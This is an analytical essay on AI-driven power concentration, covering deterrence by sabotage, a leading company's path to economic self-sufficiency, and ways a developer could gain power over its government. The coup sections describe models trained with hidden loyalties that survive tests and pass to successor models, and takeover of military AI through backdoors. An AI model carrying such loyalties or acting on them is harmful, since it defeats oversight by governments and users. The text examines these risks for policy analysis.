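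Even a credible threat may fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, argue that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. The leader therefore might as well continue. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader and an attack has a 30 per cent chance of working, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of success. Stopping is then the better choice only if the leader expects a successful attack to cause additional damage of more than 233. If the attack had a 90 per cent chance of working, additional damage of about 11 would be enough.

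Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader carries on. It would still slow the leader, which has to spend money and effort on defences instead of research and may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. Other states also learn something about the leader's intentions if it refuses every inspection and fortifies its data centres.

The opposite approach is to make AI projects harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Resilience lowers p, so it could discourage an attack, but it would also remove one of the few ways foreign states can quickly restrain an American leader. MAIM's supporters want AI projects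 to stay vulnerable. A company would find this hard to accept, because thieves may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as a rival state.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, that delay needs only the first two steps, so its chance is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures are personal judgements, but they show why a rival might be able to damage a leader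 without being able to control it.

### A company as the target

Most of this debate treats the United States and China as single decision-makers. Delaney acknowledges that in America private companies make many of the important decisions about AI, although he expects the government to take a larger role if China starts attacking. A threat against a company involves at least three parties, because an attack on its data centres in Virginia or Texas is also an attack on the United States.

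The company has no deterrent of its own, because it has no armed forces and American law forbids it to hack an attacker's computers in retaliation. It has to rely on the US government to retaliate, and the attacker's cost C depends on whether the government would. A government that relied on the company's models for defence would have strong reason to respond. But if the company had defied the government or begun to threaten it, officials might respond weakly or even welcome the damage, which could make the company easier for foreign states to attack.

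The company may also take risks that its government would refuse, because its owners and staff would receive much of the benefit if it succeeded, while the whole country would suffer if a rival state attacked and the conflict spread. A foreign state might do better to threaten the US government, which could order the company to stop, though export controls alone would not end work on an internal model.

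Washington might also decide not to interfere. MIRI's essay suggests that a government may let private firms press ahead because it fears any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. Officials would find it politically hard to restrain an American company at China's request, even if they privately agreed the company had gone too far.

The location of a company's data centres can affect whether a threat to attack them is credible. A data centre in the Gulf is not on American soil, so an attacker might expect a milder American response, though it would also have to consider how the host country would respond. If the company rented space in a building that also served banks and hospitals, an attack would harm many others and C would rise. These factors don't protect a developer from rival companies, but a company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime, and it could be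 prosecuted for the threat alone.

A large enough capability lead could eventually give the company a deterrent. If its systems could disable a foreign state's networks, that state would have to fear retaliation from the company as well as from the US government. Such retaliation would be illegal and could turn the US government against the company, so a foreign state might doubt the threat. The threat would be more credible if the company no longer feared its own government.

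### How better defences could prompt an early attack

A leader in AI may also become a leader in cyber defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a frontier project could use so many AI systems to find and fix its software flaws that even a powerful state would struggle to break in. An attacker with weaker AI would be searching for flaws the leader had already fixed. In the table above, if better defences cut p, the open cyberattack's chance of success, from 0.3 to 0.1, that threat would no longer be credible. But nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. If it helps attackers more, p might fall slowly or not at all.

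Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if sabotage and hacking stopped working, deterrence would rest on physical attack alone, since strong cyber defences would not protect a building from missiles. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

A rival that expected its chance of success to fall would also have reason to attack preventively, before it was sure that the threat would develop. Suppose again that L is 100 and C is 20, and that the rival sees an even chance that the leader is seeking dominance. An attack now has a 50 per cent chance of working, so it averts an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. Subtracting C leaves an average gain of 5. If the rival waits six months, it will know whether the danger is real and can avoid attacking a harmless project. The value of waiting depends on how p, the chance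 that an attack works, changes in that time.

| p after six months | Average gain from attacking now | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 |

If the chance that an attack succeeds, p, stays at 0.5, waiting is clearly better. If the leader's defences will reduce p to 0.1, an attack will no longer be worthwhile even when the danger is real, so the rival does better to attack now, despite an even chance that the company poses no threat. Improving defences can therefore make a company safer in the long run but put it in more danger in the months before they are ready.

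Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes how this fear could spread. Each side suspects that seeming close to superintelligence would provoke the other to attack, so each considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might be especially tempted by preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the uncertain period before AGI or the race itself would be more dangerous. The calculation above suggests one reason to worry about the earlier period, when rivals know least and can still do the most damage.

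History gives some reason to doubt that a great power would use force to stop a leader. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons. It acted against Iran's programme more recently, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Low-level sabotage is much easier to imagine, because states already carry out cyberattacks regularly.

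A leader could also reduce a rival's motive to attack by making its own success less threatening. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But if a rival expected that an attack could no longer succeed by then, it would have to decide whether to attack before it knew of the offer.

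The promise would also have to hold after the leader no longer needed to keep it. Delaney suggests training the leading AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that restriction. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight restriction. A private company could adopt this rule for its own models, but a foreign government would need a way to inspect them and assurance that the US government would not later order the company to remove the rule.

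## Whether a leader could become economically self-sufficient

A company that needed nothing from outsiders would have little to fear from a supplier's refusal, a closed market or a trade embargo. A large capability lead might bring a company closer to that position in three steps. First, its AI would earn money to buy more compute. AI systems would then take over work the company now pays people and other firms to do, such as designing chips and planning power stations. Finally, automated factories would make the chips, generators and machines that outsiders now supply, including the machines for building more factories.

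An AI developer could become self-sufficient in steps, each ending a different kind of dependence. With enough revenue, it would no longer need lenders. If AI did its research, it would no longer have to worry about its best staff leaving. But it would still depend on a handful of chip suppliers until it could make its own chips, and this last step would probably take longest because it requires physical construction.

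### How far $70 billion is from the world economy

A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year would still be tiny compared with the world economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, so the developer's revenue would be 0.07 per cent of it. If world output is nearer $117 trillion, the share is 0.06 per cent.

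The developer's revenue would have to grow about 1,430-fold to match $100 trillion. If revenue multiplies by g each year, that takes ln(1,430) / ln(g) years, which is 6.6 years at threefold annual growth and 3.2 years at tenfold.

| Year | Revenue if it triples each year | Revenue if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.07 trillion | $0.07 trillion |
| 1 | $0.21 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
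| 2 | $0.63 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 3 | $1.9 trillion | $70 trillion |
| 4 | $5.7 trillion | $700 trillion |
| 5 | $17 trillion | |
| 6 | $51 trillion | |
| 7 | $153 trillion | |

Comparing the company's revenue with world output overstates its share of the economy, because world output counts only value added, which is what each firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. A developer that sells $70 billion of AI services and pays $50 billion for rented chips and other inputs adds only $20 billion. From that base, its value added would match world output in 7.8 years if it tripled every year, or in 3.7 years if it grew tenfold every year.

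A more serious problem is that a company's revenue is limited by what its customers can spend. If revenue tripled every year for five years, customers would have to pay the company $17 trillion a year, about a sixth of what the world now produces. To grow much beyond that, the company would have to make its customers far richer or start producing things for itself. Falling prices could also hold revenue down. If AI made legal work nearly free, the company might supply much more of it and earn less.

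Physical production would probably grow more slowly than the table assumes. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, using American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Today extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of output. An automated economy could put most of its output into making more machines. Binder finds such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. At one doubling a year, 1,430-fold growth takes 10.5 years.

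Binder's estimate uses production methods from 2017, and he expects better methods to be faster. But the estimate is for an economy that is already automated, whereas a developer would begin with rented chips and almost no factories.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

A company might gain a lasting advantage long before it matched the world economy. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself, so that followers cannot realistically restore the balance in time unless there is a large outside shock. The leader need not be able to coerce anyone, and its advantage could still end if conditions changed.

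Sytsma's model has two economies, or blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them:

- technology (x), or how capable each bloc's AI is
- deployment (z), or how much of the bloc's work AI does
- hardware (h), or how much equipment the bloc has to run its AI

These gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal. AI can replace people at every task. The leader enjoys a head start of 3 to 24 months, and once that fades the gaps change each year as follows:

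- technology: λ₁x + βz
- deployment: ρx + λ₂z
- hardware: λ₃h + μy

Here y is the gap in income per person. A negative λ means a gap shrinks by itself as the follower imitates or invests. The leader learns from using its AI (β), finds more uses for better AI (ρ) and spends part of its extra income on hardware (μ). If it tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, deployment slows, and it learns only from the AI that runs.

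If λ₁ is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by more than imitation can offset, and the lead compounds. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the lead can still compound through use. With plentiful hardware, this happens when β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. The lead grows because β × ρ is 0.81 and λ₁ × λ₂ is only 0.04. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25. The lead erodes because β × ρ is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 for λ₁ × λ₂.

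When hardware is scarce, the condition becomes β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ), so reinvestment matters more. In another of Sytsma's examples, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and every λ is −0.15. That lead would compound if hardware were plentiful, because 0.08 exceeds 0.0225, but not if hardware were scarce, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. Suppliers who ration chips might therefore stop a lead from growing. But a leader that put enough of its income into hardware could benefit from the shortage, since poorer rivals would find it harder to keep up.

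Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Ordinary investment responded to higher productivity immediately in half the runs and gradually in the other half.

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
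| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged, however long the head start. The others diverged, but often slowly. In those that did not reach the 100-fold mark, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

These percentages reflect the range of values Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which made AI progress self-reinforcing in about 62 per cent of the runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs produced a hundredfold gap, against 5 per cent of the rest, and they accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 such gaps. The upper limit of 0.5 depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress would survive imitation. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2, and only about 41 per cent of the runs would have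 self-reinforcing progress.

The model is more useful for comparing ways to restrain a leader. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, infrastructure and learning prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries prevented the gap in 19 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress and 1 per cent with it. Earlier action worked better. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

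Sytsma acknowledges that the model leaves out alliances, detailed trade links and the possibility that AI systems escape their owners' control. The model also treats all output as one good and keeps the strength of each feedback constant. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible if AI can't fully replace people, though its timing would probably change.

The comparison between blocs could overstate or understate a company's chances of becoming self-sufficient. A bloc's income includes everything its people and firms earn, while a company has only its after-tax profits. A company's closest rivals may also work in the same city, buy from the same suppliers and hire its staff, so they should be able to imitate it faster than countries imitate each other. However, a company can reinvest nearly all its profits, which no country could do with its income.

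### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leading country could produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. Today countries grow roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots do the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases output further. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger.

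Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. Their outputs are 4 and 1.33 after five years, and 20 and 1.82 after nine, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 11. A year later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

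Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if everyone else had similar AI, the other three quarters could outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others in this way. Forethought thinks AI might raise the US share above that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent.

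Even a country with 70 per cent of world output could not make everything. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that a country could decouple gradually, or accept a short fall in output in order to dominate later. Threatening to do either might also win it better terms of trade. Members of a bloc would have another reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25.

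Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It also suggests that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy and materials in space. It admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Using a separate model, RAND estimates that adopting AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points, which would be remarkable but far short of the economy doubling every year.

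A larger economy also may not give a country control over others. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, notes that the American economy is about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. The post's author replies that such a large economic lead would eventually bring the technology to disarm them, but admits that this is speculative.

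### What changes for a company

Forethought calls it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could grow economically larger than the rest of the world combined. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

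The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year could never buy enough and would need machines that make more machines. If $1 trillion of these machines doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year. At that rate, the same growth would take nine years.

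The author later became less sceptical, though he would still bet against the company. He reasoned that the factories might start doubling only after a burst of AI research had given the company much better AI. In the LessWrong comments he describes the most plausible version as a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and keeps getting shorter. The doubling time has to shorten because, at a steady doubling each month, $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, only 4 per cent of the world's physical capital.

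A company has one advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, whereas a government would have to restrain many firms that each want the revenue. But the company would start much smaller and would need its government to tolerate the project.

A company could become self-sufficient without outgrowing the rest of the world. It could survive an embargo with 1 per cent of the world's capital if that included every essential stage of production, whereas a company that owned half the world's factories could still have to stop work because it lacked a single imported machine. Self-sufficiency on the smaller scale is more affordable, but it requires expertise in hundreds of industries, many of which only operate cheaply on a large scale.

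### Chips, power and other bottlenecks

According to a technical note from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the size of any AI-driven boom depends partly on whether land, energy or materials run short. Better AI would shorten some of the delays in getting these inputs, but would also make the scarce ones more valuable to everyone who could use them.

Chip factories are the hardest part of becoming self-sufficient. Sytsma cites construction records in which factories took 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres took 1.25 to 5.5 years. AI could help design a factory and reduce the number of faulty chips, but the factory would still need machines from ASML. Kokotajlo argues in the LessWrong comments that if ASML refused to sell them, a company with superhuman AI could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to help build similar machines in under six months. The post gives reasons to doubt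 this. ASML keeps important data on computers with no internet connection and in its engineers' heads, and building its factories took many years of its suppliers' output. Until a company had copied the knowledge and the factories, better AI would mostly increase its demand for chips made by others.

Electricity supply is also slow to expand, in this case because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder estimates that even in an all-out investment boom, generation would take about four years to double, then two more years to double again. AI might find better sites or run the grid more efficiently, but more AI also uses more power, and a leader would have to bid against every other developer for turbines.

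A shortage of minerals seems less likely to stop growth. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so Binder expects even large increases in its costs to do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. But an input's cost is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do. If a company can't get the rare earths its motors need, it can't make the motors, however little the rare earths used to cost. AI may find new deposits quickly, but the mines would still have to be dug.

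AI would at first worsen shortages on building sites. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods and drawing more people into factory jobs. Robots could ease the shortages later, once there were enough of them.

Permits depend even less on the company's abilities. AI can write an application in an hour, but it can't make neighbours or judges respond any faster. Binder replies that builders would move to whichever state or country let them build, because the profits would be enormous. Moving would help with a slow planning office, but less with a national government that wanted to stop the company, since that government could forbid it to take its technology abroad.

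Better AI helps most with robots. Industrial arms have been strong and precise for decades, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. AI could control them instead, and the hardware is fairly cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of somebody paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, though this leaves out power, repairs and the cost of the AI. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If one task in twenty still needed people, workers freed from other tasks could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short.

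Most of these delays last years, while the measured leads between developers last months. To become self-sufficient before a rival caught up, a company would need either a far longer lead than any developer has had since GPT-4 or a way to build factories many times faster than anyone does now.

### Whether rivals would copy the gains

A follower could copy some of the leader's inventions by distilling its models or by buying its machines and taking them apart. Forethought thinks such copying is the best objection to its own argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, where their AI would help build new machines. If several companies competed for this business, foreign manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

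Kokotajlo replies that imitation would be too slow. If the leader's research ran at 100 times human speed, engineers elsewhere might need months to understand a machine that would be obsolete before they finished. The leader could keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would do the sensitive work and few people would know the secrets.

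The post answers that followers would also have AI, a little behind the leader's, and that copying should remain easier than inventing. It grants that a six-month gap during an intelligence explosion might be too large for this to work. But once the explosion ended, followers would get equally good AI, and they could still catch up if building the new industry took many more years.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast factories can multiply. If they double every month, the leader needs to keep its secrets for less than a year, and Kokotajlo's reply is strong. If they double every year, it needs to stay ahead for most of a decade, while staff leave, products reach customers and rivals buy more chips. Binder's estimate and the construction times support the slower case, but both are based on present methods, and a company with much better AI than anyone has today might find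 faster ones.

If the company kept its best systems secret, it would also lose some of the help it needs. ASML could demand a large share of the profits and, if refused, wait six months and work with the next developer instead. If the company offered ASML its best AI in exchange for cooperation, it would risk strengthening a firm that also supplied its rivals. Buying ASML outright would avoid this problem, but governments would have to approve the sale.

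Factories are harder to hide or move than a model, and the state that controls the land can tax, regulate or seize them. A company that replaced its suppliers with its own factories could therefore have more property for its own government to take.

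## Whether a leader could gain power over its own government

Some writers think a company with a large enough capability lead could threaten its government more than the government could threaten it, even though a government can seize a company's factories. The worry exists inside the industry too. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed to their data centres, expertise and possible influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users.

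### Cotra's argument

Cotra's argument in a post on Planned Obsolescence begins with the need to use AI to defend against AI. AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them fast enough. Cotra expects the same elsewhere. Auditors may need AI to detect fraud by AI, and police may need their own drones to stop assassinations by drone. Eventually every army would depend on AI, because nothing else could protect it from other armies' AI.

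While several companies offer AI of similar quality, no single company controls the AI that people can use to protect themselves. But a burst of automated research could turn one company's small lead into a vast one. Public institutions and rival AI systems might then be unable to protect anyone from the leader's AI. If that AI were Claude, Cotra writes, people might have to rely entirely on Claude itself for protection against it.

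She describes two possibilities. The company might sell its AI to the state, whose police and armed forces would come to rely on it completely. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive instead of the lawful chain of command, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

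| Step | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading developers are within months of each other | Observed |
| Defenders need AI to keep up with AI | Observed for software flaws, conjecture for most other fields |
| AI makes AI research several times faster | Conjecture |
| A few months' lag becomes a vast capability gap | Conjecture, though it follows if research speeds up enough |
| The state relies completely on one company's AI | Conjecture, with a mild precedent at the Pentagon |
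| The company develops weapons that threaten the state | Conjecture |

Cotra acknowledges that both possibilities depend on a fast research burst. A state can become dependent on one company's AI only by buying it and letting the alternatives lapse, so officials would have chances to change course. A company that armed itself would not need the state's cooperation, but it would have to make physical weapons without anyone stopping it.

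### How AI could replace a conspiracy

A coup normally needs many people's help. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders and officials have to keep the country running, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that advanced AI could do these people's work, so a small group would no longer need their consent.

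One route to power is AI that is openly loyal to an individual leader. A president might have military AI trained to obey him personally, so that he would not have to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd. This would help a president more than a company, since no army is likely to buy weapons that openly take orders from the manufacturer. Inside the company, however, a chief executive could use obedient AI to replace staff who might object.

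Hidden loyalties would be more useful to a company. Its leaders could train a model to behave as customers expect while secretly serving the leaders themselves. A plotter who recruits army officers one at a time risks exposure with each, but a loyalty trained into a model is present in every copy. The model could also pass the loyalty on to models it helps to train. 80,000 Hours describes how successive generations of models might carry it into the military, and warns that even rigorous tests might not find it. If the company's AI were much better than everyone else's, the buyers' own AI would be poorly equipped to look for hidden loyalties.

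The last factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Such a group could have AI do the work of the planners, hackers and weapons engineers it would otherwise have to recruit, while its opponents would have only weaker systems. The primer adds that a thief who copied the model could gain the same power.

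A plot is more likely to stay secret if fewer people have to know about it. Suppose each of those people has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is then 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of people. This is about 0.004 per cent for 500 people, 36 per cent for 50 and 90 per cent for five. In practice, people influence each other, so the chances are not independent, and a plotter who needed only five people would choose the most loyal. The calculation also assumes that the AI itself never refuses or reports anyone.

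### Lobbying, dependence, merger and seizure

A company can have power over a government without overthrowing it. When it lobbies, it tries to persuade officials who can still refuse. Developers did this in 2024 when they opposed California's shutdown requirement. AI could intensify lobbying. 80,000 Hours imagines a separate campaign for each member of Congress, including money and superhuman help with re-election, but says nobody knows how well this would work. Spending records, officials' diaries and laws copied from a company's drafts would reveal lobbying, but they wouldn't show that the government could no longer refuse.

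A company that the government depends on can get its way without persuading anyone, because officials are afraid of losing its product. To keep the company's AI, the government would concede up to the AI's value to it over some period, minus the value of the best alternative, plus the cost of switching. If, for example, the AI were worth $100 billion, the best alternative $95 billion, and switching cost $5 billion, the government would concede up to $10 billion. If the alternative were worth only $20 billion, it would concede up to $85 billion. But if the government could take over the company and run its AI for a total of $30 billion, it would have no reason to concede more than that.

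We can get some idea of S from the Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude. Maven, the military's main platform for sorting intelligence and identifying targets, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites a source who said that the contractor Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. The department missed the six-month deadline that Hegseth set in February for removing Anthropic's products. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved by 10 September. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

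Accounts of the department's last few weeks with Claude conflict. Michael said that the department had moved all its Maven work off Claude months earlier. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites BBC sources who described Claude as part of Maven and said the department was still using it for research, analysis and intelligence a week before announcing that it had stopped. After the appeal court's ruling of 25 September, the department confirmed the end of its use in a statement to MeriTalk, reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department had taken about seven months to stop using Claude.

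The Pentagon had good alternatives by then. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it had added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on its internal AI portal on 31 August. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not hampered operations. Sankar and Michael both had reason to play down the difficulty. Still, Anthropic's bargaining power seems to have come mostly from the difficulty of switching, and it was too small to stop the government from blacklisting the company. If no other model had been nearly as good, the Pentagon might not have tried to switch. Seven months is also more than twice as long as the research burst in the earlier examples.

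The best evidence of dependence would come from an exercise in which officials switched the model off and recorded what stopped working. Another sign would be an agency dropping an investigation after the company hinted it might withdraw its product. Dependence can also extend beyond software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading company might buy up semiconductor materials or sites for power stations before others realized how much they would need them.

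A company and a government can also merge their interests until it is hard to tell which controls the other. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional developer, Apex AI. To stay ahead of China, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

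In this scenario nobody has openly defied the law, so evidence that the company had gained power over the government would be indirect. It would include the share of tax revenue that came from the company, the number of its people in government posts, and whether officials ever checked its advice using someone else's AI. A government that nationalised a developer might be in much the same position if its ministers relied on the developer's systems to supervise the developer.

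In a seizure of power, the company's leaders make decisions that the law reserves for others, and lawful officials can't stop them. Before a seizure, investigators might find hidden instructions in a model's training data or large amounts of unexplained compute. Otherwise the first clear evidence might be that military systems didn't carry out their commanders' orders or that nobody enforced court rulings against the company. The leaders also might not need to seize power. By 2035 in the Apex story, the executives could take over the council by force, but they already get the decisions they want.

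### What stands in the way

The state controls the country's territory and has far more physical force than any developer. The company's executives live at known addresses and its data centres can't move, so police could arrest the executives or occupy the buildings within hours. The export order of June 2026 took two models offline in a day. But officials have to know that something is wrong and be able to act without the company's help. If police planned a raid using the company's own AI, the company might find out beforehand.

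According to 80,000 Hours, a few battalions have sometimes taken power without defeating the whole army, by persuading other forces not to intervene, but coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Soldiers would have even less reason to stand aside for a software executive than for a general. A company that wanted power would probably do better to help a president or minister who already had legal authority over the armed forces. Government oversight is therefore an uncertain protection, because officials who gain control of an AI company could use it to seize power themselves.

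Employees are a serious obstacle to a coup as long as the company needs hundreds of them. They can refuse to train a hidden loyalty into a model, or tell the authorities about one. They become less of an obstacle as AI takes over their work. Plotters would then have to trust the AI instead, and might not attempt a coup if they doubted that it would stay loyal afterward.

Other developers also make a takeover harder. While their models are about as good as the leader's, the government can use them to search the leader's systems for hidden loyalties and to defend its networks. After a research burst by the leader, those models might be too weak for either job. The government could still keep the leader's AI out of its most important military systems and rely on older software and human staff there. Those systems would perform worse, which would be hard to accept if a foreign rival were using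 the best AI available.

Building weapons would probably take the company longer than designing them. Even if its AI produced a superior design in a week, the company would still need materials, factories and tests, which suppliers or inspectors might notice. A short burst of research could end before the factories were ready. A biological weapon would need much less equipment, but it would be more useful for blackmail than for governing a country.

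The company could save most of this time by taking control of weapons that already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over military AI, including backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyber-warfare. These methods work only on forces the state has already automated. The company's chances of success therefore depend heavily on how quickly the armed forces give AI control of their weapons and how many suppliers they use.

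*Will there be an AI hegemon?* argues that a company or government is much less likely to become dominant if superintelligence takes ten years to arrive than if it comes suddenly. Its evidence is that conquerors such as Napoleon did well while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and typically failed once they slowed down. Inside one country, a slow transition would similarly give legislators and courts time to coordinate against a developer that was gaining power over the government.

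### The East India Company

A private company, the East India Company, has ruled a large territory with its own army before. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave its founders, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let the company raise troops and wage war, partly because its trading posts were too far away for the English state to protect. It remained mainly a trading company for about its first 150 years.

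In 1757 Robert Clive, an officer of the British East India Company, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men. The ruler's army was many times larger, but Clive had made a secret deal with one of its commanders, who held his troops back. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The company used the taxes to hire more soldiers, mostly Indians, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers.

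Parliament took control in stages:

| Year | Law | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act | Created a governor-general and council in Bengal, and made the company show ministers its letters on revenue and military affairs |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | Put the company's government of India under a board of commissioners in London |
| 1813 | Charter Act | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except for tea |
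| 1833 | Charter Act | Ended its remaining trade and left it to govern India for the Crown |
| 1858 | Government of India Act | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown, after many of its Indian soldiers had rebelled |

The East India Company had considerable influence in London. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the House of Commons. In 1783 the company campaigned against a bill that would have handed its affairs to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from George III, who then dismissed the government that had proposed it. But the next government, led by Pitt, passed a milder act within a year. Although the company had seized power in Bengal, it never came close to doing so in Britain.

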